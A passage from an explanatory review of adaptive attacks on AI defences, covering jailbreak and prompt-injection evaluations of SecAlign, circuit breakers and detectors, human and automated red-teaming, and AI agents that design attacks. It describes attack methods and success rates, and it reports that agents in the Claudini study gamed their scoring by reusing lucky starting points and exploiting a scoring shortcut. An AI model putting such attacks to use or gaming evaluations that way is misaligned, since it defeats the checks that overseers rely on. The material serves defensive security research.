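The 12 claims could still be true. Unlimited computing time might make robust classification much easier, and Tramèr acknowledges that nobody has ruled this out. But the evidence suggests that it wouldn't. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, and its failures on new images suggest a shortage of data rather than computing power. The construction needs no extra data, so it shouldn't overcome that shortage. The simpler explanation for the claims is that most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, as had many of those that Carlini and Wagner evaded.

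The check catches only figures that are implausibly good for their time, so a plausible claim can still be wrong. Certified defences offer a cleaner comparison, because their figures don't depend on the strength of the attack used in testing. One certified classifier had 39% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, which implies that a slow detector could reach 39% at 8/255. Other researchers separately built a practical certified detector that reached 37%. At twice those budgets, the figures were 33% and 32%.

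## Adaptive attacks on language-model defences

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its developers train it to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model answer such a request anyway. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides an instruction in an email, web page or file that the model reads, and the model obeys it. Researchers usually report the attack success rate for both, so lower figures are better for the defence.

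### From pixels to words

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that adversarial problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate for language models than for image classifiers.

The definition is less precise for language models because there is no agreed perturbation budget. Jailbreaks don't need one, as image attacks do, because the model should not give the harmful answer to any input. Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) add a practical reason in *May I have your Attention?*. Models can now read tens of thousands of tokens at once, so a long injected passage may well go unnoticed.

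Attacks on language models are also harder to find, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change and no tiny change turns one token into another. This is true even though there are far fewer inputs to try. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an attacker who controls 25 of them has 10^125 options, compared with 10^3,780 permitted images around one CIFAR-10 photograph. Pandya and colleagues ran a standard gradient-guided search on 50 examples, then repeated it with random suggestions in place of the gradient-based ones. Averaged over several runs, the two did about equally well. On an image classifier, a random search that does as well as PGD is a warning sign of gradient masking. On a language model it may be normal, so the check is much less useful.

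Evaluation is harder because someone has to judge whether an answer is harmful, and testers mostly use another language model for this. Rando and colleagues point out that such judges may count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, and that attackers can fool them. A defence whose filter resembles the judge will also get an inflated score. Prompt injections are easier to score when the attacker wants the model to take an action, such as sending an email, because a program can check whether it did. Commercial models also change without notice, so other researchers often can't repeat a test.

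### SecAlign

Two well-known defences use a frozen copy of the original model during training. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, train a model to prefer the answer to the user's instruction over the answer to an injected one. The loss for each example is

−log σ( β · [ log( p(y₊|x) / p₀(y₊|x) ) − log( p(y₋|x) / p₀(y₋|x) ) ] )

Here x is an input containing an injected instruction, y₊ is the answer to the user, and y₋ is the answer to the injection. For a given answer, p is its probability under the model being trained, and p₀ is its probability under the frozen copy. The function σ is the sigmoid, and β is 0.1.

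At the start of training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the log-probability of y₋ then falls by 20 and that of y₊ doesn't change, the loss drops to 0.13. A further fall of 20 reduces it only to 0.02, and moving further would gain little. The frozen copy limits drift in this way, which helps to keep the model useful. The limit is loose because the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so both answers could become less likely together. The resistance to injections comes from the model's learned preference for y₊ over y₋.

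Chen and colleagues made SecAlign's training injections in advance from fixed patterns, because optimising a single injection could take over half an hour. SecAlign therefore lacks the inner step of adversarial training, which optimises attacks against the model as it trains.

In the defence's original tests, fixed attacks never succeeded. The strongest optimised attacks succeeded 1% of the time on a Mistral model and 8% on a Llama-3 model, compared with 89% and 97% without a defence. Pandya and colleagues attacked both defended models with full access to the weights, using the standard search and a new attack designed around the models' architecture. The table gives success rates by the number of tokens the attacker could choose freely.

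| Tokens | Llama-3, standard | Llama-3, new | Mistral, standard | Mistral, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 25 | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 30 | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 35 | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

Each figure comes from 40 examples, so one example changes a figure by 2.5 percentage points. Using extra tokens is fair because Chen and colleagues' threat model allows injected text of any length. The extra length doesn't fully explain the results, since the standard attack with 20 tokens already did far better on Mistral than the designers had reported. AI agents have since designed their own attacks on models trained this way.

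### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, target jailbreaks and act on the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The loss has two terms:

c₁ · max( 0, cos( h₀(x_harm), h(x_harm) ) ) + c₂ · ‖ h₀(x_safe) − h(x_safe) ‖₂

Here h is a representation in the model being trained, and h₀ is the corresponding one in the frozen original. The first term pushes the model's representations of harmful text away from the original's until the two are at right angles and their cosine is 0. The second term keeps the model's representations of harmless text close to the original's, much as an anchor does for CLIP. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both.

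Zou and colleagues argued that training a model to move the representations behind harmful answers should work against any attack, since those representations don't depend on how the attacker obtained the answer. The defence works against any attack only if every way of producing a harmful answer uses representations that training has moved.

The reported average attack success rates fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3 and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral. These averages overstate the defence's strength because they are taken over ten conditions, including one with no attack, instead of counting the worst result for each request. The best single attack on Mistral succeeded 23.3% of the time, so the rate based on worst results would be at least 23.3%.

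Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, re-examined one of the ten conditions, in which the attacker directly sets the numbers that represent the input tokens, without any limit. The attack originally succeeded 9.6% of the time on Llama-3 and 15.7% on Mistral. Changing the optimiser and starting point raised these rates to 51.7% and 57.2%. Checking 20 responses per request instead of one raised both to 100%.

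Schwinn and Geisler call this attacker unrealistically strong for closed models, and the same attack also succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers. Like the unlimited-budget check for image classifiers, their result shows that the original attack was too weak, but it provides little evidence about attackers who must use real text. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites further attacks that bypassed defences based on internal representations, and treats adaptive testing as a prerequisite for credible safety claims.

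### Scale's human study

In August 2024 the data company Scale AI tested whether people could jailbreak defended language models more effectively than software could. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, gave experienced testers 240 harmful requests and chat access to each of four defended models. Each tester had 30 minutes per request. A second tester started afresh if the first had only partly succeeded, and a third did so if a reviewer rejected the result. GPT-4o then checked every success the reviewers had approved.

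The testers' success rate exceeded 70% against defences whose reported rates were in single digits under automated, single-message tests. It was 70.4% on Cygnet, a model that combines circuit breakers with other controls, although every attack using real text had failed in the designers' tests. On the three open defences, the testers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. The testers also found Cygnet easier to break than the plain circuit-breaker model, but it had been harder to break in automated tests.

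The comparison doesn't isolate human skill, because the testers could hold a conversation and adjust the model's randomness, while the automated attacks had a single message each. About 92% of the testers' successful jailbreaks took more than one message. Li and colleagues also say that human testing costs orders of magnitude more. The study gives firmer evidence that the original tests left out conversations of several messages, which are an ordinary way of using a chatbot.

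### Twelve defences re-attacked

In the largest audit of this kind, *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve defences, most of which had been reported to keep attack success rates near zero. For each defence, they chose the methods they thought most likely to work from gradient-guided search, an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, search guided by a language model, and human attackers.

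Seven of the defences add instructions, filters or checks around an existing model. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools to do office and travel tasks. The fixed attack comes with the benchmark. The adaptive search could query the system up to 800 times per scenario. The last column counts only the scenarios where the search succeeded.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Harmless tasks completed | Median queries |
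|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 13 |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 75% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 73% | 14 |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 39% | 30 |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 39% | 46 |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 72% | 21 |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 59% | 22 |
| MELON (compares two runs) | 0% | 89% | 58% | 20 |

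PIGuard resisted attack best, but with it the system completed only about half as many harmless tasks. The fixed attack is a poor measure of vulnerability even for undefended models. It never succeeded against undefended GPT-5 Mini, while the adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time.

On a Llama model, the search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time with no information about the defence and 95% of the time with its full design.

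The other five defences did no better. Attacks on Meta SecAlign, a larger and improved SecAlign model, had a reported success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, which the search raised to 96%. The trained attacker succeeded on every request against circuit breakers and against StruQ, SecAlign's predecessor, which had stopped nearly all handwritten injections but had already shown weakness against optimised ones. It also succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds an optimised instruction to the prompt. Data Sentinel, a detector that checks whether an input stops a model from repeating a secret, had reportedly missed almost no attacks, but it missed every one in the new tests.

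All twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested failed, but this doesn't show that every kind of defence fails, because they left out systems that plan all their actions before reading any untrusted text. An injection can't change such a plan, so their attacks would have failed in most of the scenarios. These designs suit only some tasks, since a model often has to read an email before it can know what to do.

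More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes in a public contest, and together they broke every scenario. The automated search attempted 29 of the same scenarios and broke 69% of them, but this compares one run of a program with the combined attempts of many people. Individually, the best human attackers were still slightly ahead in 2025. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two.

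### A stronger result in 2026

*PISmith* (2026) describes an attacker model trained with reinforcement learning, using only the target's responses. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a separate PISmith attacker against each of four versions of the open model Qwen3.6-27B. An attack counted as successful if any of ten attempts worked. All three defences used the same training data.

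| Training | Fixed attacks | Simple adaptive attack | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| Meta SecAlign | 28.9% | 5.5% | 94.0% |
| Reward for the whole answer | 15.0% | 2.3% | 61.2% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 0.2% | 9.0% |

The second column would have made Meta SecAlign look nearly safe.

SecOPD also relies on a frozen copy of the original model, but shows it different text. In SecAlign, the copy reads the injected instruction too. In SecOPD, the trained model answers the input with the injection, and the copy scores each token of that answer after reading the same input without it. The score for token z_t is

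log p₀( z_t | clean input ) − log p( z_t | injected input )

where both models also see the earlier tokens of the answer. Suppose the trained model starts to obey the injection with a token it gives a probability of 0.5, and the copy gives that token 0.001. The score is −6.2, and training makes the token less likely. Tokens that answer the user score close to zero or above, so one answer can contain both encouraged and discouraged parts. The idea resembles the image penalties that pull the output on an altered image towards the output on the clean one.

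SecOPD averaged 88.1% on seven tests of usefulness, the same as the undefended model. But the 9.0% attack success rate is best treated as provisional, because it was reported by the defence's designers and PISmith doesn't use the model's weights, which anyone can download. An attacker that learns from its successes also has little to learn from when it rarely succeeds, so a low rate may partly reflect a failed search, as it does when a gradient vanishes. The scoring was also strict, because two judge models each had to confirm a success three times.

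Peng and colleagues also report a 4.7% attack success rate against SecOPD on AgentDojo, but only for a fixed attack. The rate for Meta SecAlign on the same test was 5.5%, and Nasr and colleagues' search had already broken an earlier Meta SecAlign model on that benchmark. The 4.7% figure is therefore weak evidence that SecOPD protects models that use tools, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that future attacks may break it.

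### Raising the attacker's cost

A defence that attackers can break may still be worth having if breaking it takes more resources. Rando and colleagues discuss a version of this argument, that layers of safeguards may lower the chance of failure enough. They accept that such layers have protected users, but warn that complicated and secret systems are hard to test. They also distinguish reducing average failures from improving worst-case security, which they think has barely improved. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors stop some unsophisticated attacks, but don't consider a defence secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day.

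I think the reply is sound, but it is about how much effort an attack takes, which a success rate after unlimited effort can't test. A tester would have to plot success against the attacker's effort for the same model with and without the defence, adapting the attack to each.

The closest measurement of this kind is the number of queries in Nasr and colleagues' audit. The median successful search took 14 queries against Llama-3.3 70B and 37 against Meta SecAlign, which is built from that model. PIGuard raised the median for Gemini 2.5 Pro from 13 to 46. Still, a few dozen queries are unlikely to deter anyone with a serious motive. The medians leave out failed searches, so they understate how many queries an attack needs, especially against PIGuard, where 29% of searches failed.

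Human effort is harder to compare. Successful jailbreaks in Scale's study took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence, but without times for an undefended model, we can't tell how much time the defences added. In the 2025 contest, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash alone and 23.8% succeeded when the PromptGuard detector was added. The detector is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference more plausibly reflects who took part and what they had already learned.

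Effort per attack can also be misleading when attackers share their work. If an injection takes a week to find but then works on a thousand users, the attackers spend about ten minutes per victim. A tester would therefore need to try each successful attack on new tasks and other users' data, and count the harmless requests that the defence blocks.

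## Attacks designed by AI agents

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that no automated tool, however sophisticated, would ever be able to evaluate a defence comprehensively. They supported this with an informal "no-free-lunch theorem", which holds that for any attack, someone can build a non-robust defence that stops it. They also noted that AutoAttack, a fixed suite of attacks, had only partly broken two defences that they broke completely.

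The theorem is convincing for a fixed attack, but a program that reads a defence's code and writes a new attack for it isn't fixed in that sense. If we treat the whole program as one fixed procedure, the argument applies to human experts too, since nobody can promise to break every weak defence. The practical question is how much of the expert's work a program can take over. A conference reviewer of Tramèr and colleagues' paper raised this question. The reviewer agreed with the claim in general, but asked how many of the thirteen defences needed a careful adaptive attack, since better PGD settings had been enough for many of them.

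### Searching a menu of known techniques

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, automated part of the work a year later. They collected the techniques that experts reuse into a menu of attacks, losses and changes to the network. Their tool searches the menu in three stages:

1. It tries removing each layer, or approximating the layer's gradient, and keeps the version of the network on which a standard attack works best.
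2. It tries many attacks and settings on a few images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats until one attack is left.
3. It looks for a further attack that works on the images the first one failed to break.

The altered network only helps to produce the images, and the tool always tests them against the real defence. The menu of attacks includes old, weak ones because a weak attack sometimes gets past a detector that would catch a strong one.

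On 10 of 24 defended models, the tool found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the other 14 it did about as well or slightly better. Yao and colleagues conceded that inventing truly new attacks could not yet be automated. Tramèr and colleagues had broken thirteen defences without new techniques, so this limit is less serious than it sounds.

People still had to write the list of options. According to Nasr and colleagues, the best way to break most image defences was for a person to write and run code. Language models can now write code, so they might be able to write these attacks too.

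### AutoAdvExBench

Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AutoAdvExBench* using agents, which are language models that can run programs, read the results and decide what to do next. Two of the researchers, Carlini and Tramèr, had also made the 2020 claim.

Carlini and colleagues began with nearly all of the 612,495 papers posted on a preprint server over ten years. Automatic filters reduced these to 1,652 possible defences, and manual checks left 211 that had public code and differed enough from one another. They could not get most of the code to run after a few hours' work, usually because it needed outdated software or lacked instructions. This left 51 implementations from 46 papers. They also added 24 defences from a Google self-study course, all of them real defences rewritten to be easy to analyse.

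For each defence, the agent can use the paper, the source code, a working function that runs the defended model, and 1,000 images. It must return altered versions of these images within a max-norm budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST. It may use any method and any amount of compute. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy under attack is less than half its clean accuracy.

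The table gives the share of defences that the agents broke. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from the preprint and the others from the final paper.

| Attacker | Teaching-style defences | Real defences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

Even a perfect attacker would probably score below 100% on the real defences, because some of them work. Networks trained with TRADES or MART, both of which are in the collection, keep more than half their clean accuracy under AutoAttack. When an agent fails to break one of these, the scoring counts a correct result as a failure.

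### Why real code was harder

The preprint's agent works in four steps. It writes a function that runs the defended model, gets gradients to pass through that function, tries a one-step attack, and extends it to many steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first step for 31 of the 51 real defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. Of its 40 failures, 29 came in the first two steps, before it tried an attack.

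Old software explained many of the failures. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the other 35 defences, or 31%.

Other failures concerned the attack itself. In one case, to get a gradient through a difficult defence, the agent made one up that returned the sum of the pixel values. When a defence had a gradient that looked usable but led the wrong way, the agent never found a remedy, though finding one is the core of many adaptive attacks.

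Six of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke are in this collection, so the models in the preprint can be roughly compared with human experts. The models broke two of the six, k-winners-take-all and a defence that mixes each input with other images. The table shows the accuracy left after attack for four of the six. The last of these four is a detector that rejects an image if random noise changes the model's output too much, or if a further attack on the image takes too many steps. The implementations and budgets may differ, so only large differences in accuracy are informative.

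| Defence | Clean | Best agent | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 85.0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Error-correcting codes | 89.0% | 62.9% | below 5% |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | 94.0% | no working attack | below 0.5% |
| Noise and step-count detector | 49.1% | 36.4% | 0% |

The agent's result on k-winners-take-all is much better than AutoAttack's, but the models' training data may have included descriptions of the human attack, a risk of contamination that Carlini and colleagues acknowledge. The same risk applies to Sabre. Carlini (2024) had already published an attack on it in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* before Claude 3.7 Sonnet reduced one version's accuracy from 99.8% to 3.1%.

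Carlini and colleagues didn't consider contamination a major concern, because the agents' success rates were very low and didn't improve significantly when the agents were given the published attack. Both reasons depend on the models being weak, so they may not hold for stronger ones. Carlini and colleagues also warn that some of the benchmark's implementations are simplified or use poor settings, so a successful attack on one doesn't refute the original defence.

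These results are all for models released in 2024 and 2025. The benchmark's public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists only GPT-4o, o1 and versions of Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Results on a related task suggest that newer models would do better. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* describes a test using 41 known flaws in the code that runs web pages in Chrome. With occasional human hints, Claude Mythos Preview gained full control with 21 of the flaws, and GPT-5.5 with two. Chrome's code is real and complicated, and the agents in AutoAdvExBench struggled most with code of that kind.

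### Claudini

In AutoAdvExBench, an agent tries to break one defence at a time. In *Claudini* (2026), an agent instead improves the general search algorithms that find jailbreaks and prompt injections when the attacker has the model's weights. The agent starts with 33 published methods and their scores. It writes a new variant, tests it under a fixed compute budget, studies the result and repeats the process for about 100 rounds. The researchers then test the variants on targets the agent never saw.

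The best-known result concerns Meta SecAlign, the model trained to ignore injected instructions. The agents had developed their methods on three smaller, unrelated models, with random text as the target. On the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign, their best methods succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best earlier method. The task was fairly simple because the attacker only had to make the model print one fixed word.

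An earlier abstract of *Claudini* put the best existing method at 56%. The later figure of 82% is for an old method after an ordinary tuning program had optimised its settings, which probably explains most of the rise. The agents therefore lead a well-tuned rival by 18 points, rather than the 44 implied by the earlier figure.

On unseen targets, the best agent-designed methods had an average loss of 1.85 across five models, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned older method (lower is better). This result supports the claim that the agents found better algorithms, but on two of the five models an older method did better than any of the agents' methods.

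The agents also cheated in these tests. In one run, Claude ran out of real improvements and began searching for lucky random starting points and reusing its earlier answers. This greatly improved its training score but not its results on unseen targets. GPT-5.5 found a shortcut that met the scoring criteria without producing a better algorithm, and the researchers excluded it from the main comparison.

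Most of the progress came from combining old methods and adjusting their settings. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a best loss of 0.12 when it started with the full library of old methods, but only 2.12 when it started with one old method and internet access. For GPT-5.5, the losses were 1.06 and 6.03. The few new ideas mostly helped a search escape when it got stuck. The researchers regard these results as a lower bound on what agents can do, because their set-up made agents run a complete attack to test each idea, whereas a person could test parts of one.

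The results weaken the 2020 claim much as Yao and colleagues' tool did. Many successful adaptive attacks are new combinations of known parts, and agents can now find such combinations without a person listing the options in advance. But *Claudini* doesn't test whether an agent can work out why an unfamiliar defence fails. The agents in AutoAdvExBench never managed this when a gradient was misleading.

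### Agent search as a minimum test

*Claudini* proposes requiring every new defence to survive this kind of automated search, and argues that claims of robustness aren't credible otherwise. This would probably catch many of the mistakes that human audits keep finding, such as steps that are too small, an unsuitable loss or a rounding operation that blocks the gradient. It would also make up for designers' weak incentive to keep attacking their own defences, because they could leave an agent to do it.

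Cost isn't a serious obstacle for most research groups. The *Claudini* agents ran on subscriptions costing $20 to $200, and each run used five data-centre GPUs. GPT-5.5 took about 19 minutes per experiment, so 100 experiments take roughly 32 hours, or 160 GPU-hours. Testing the finished methods on the largest models required additional computing. In AutoAdvExBench, an attack on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model.

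A failed search would still give only an upper bound on robustness, possibly a very loose one. *APEX* (2026), for example, proposes a defence for models that use tools. It tried AutoDojo, an automated adaptive attack, on one benchmark and found it little more successful than the original attacks. The paper therefore left AutoDojo out of its adaptive tests as too weak to test the defence properly. Another team could have reported the same failure as evidence of robustness. *APEX* read the result correctly, but was left without an adaptive test in that setting.

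The rule would also need to set how long the agent must search. In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026), AutoDojo has Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite each injection over six rounds, using the outcome of each attempt as feedback. In Nasr and colleagues' audit, the median successful search against Gemini 2.5 Pro took at least 13 queries, even with no defence. The attackers and targets differ, but a limit of six attempts would have missed more than half of the successes in that audit.

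If every designer tests with the same model, instructions and library, they could also end up keeping changes that defeat only that particular search, as the no-free-lunch argument implies. The models and methods would therefore need regular updating. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) has already moved to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It uses the same kind of research loop to attack complete coding agents and holds back 244 cases for the final test.

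Before relying on an AI agent's failure to break a new defence, a tester can check whether the agent can break a defence that people have already broken. If it can't, its failure on the new defence is very weak evidence that the defence is robust. The attack that people used should be unpublished, since otherwise the agent may reproduce it from memory.
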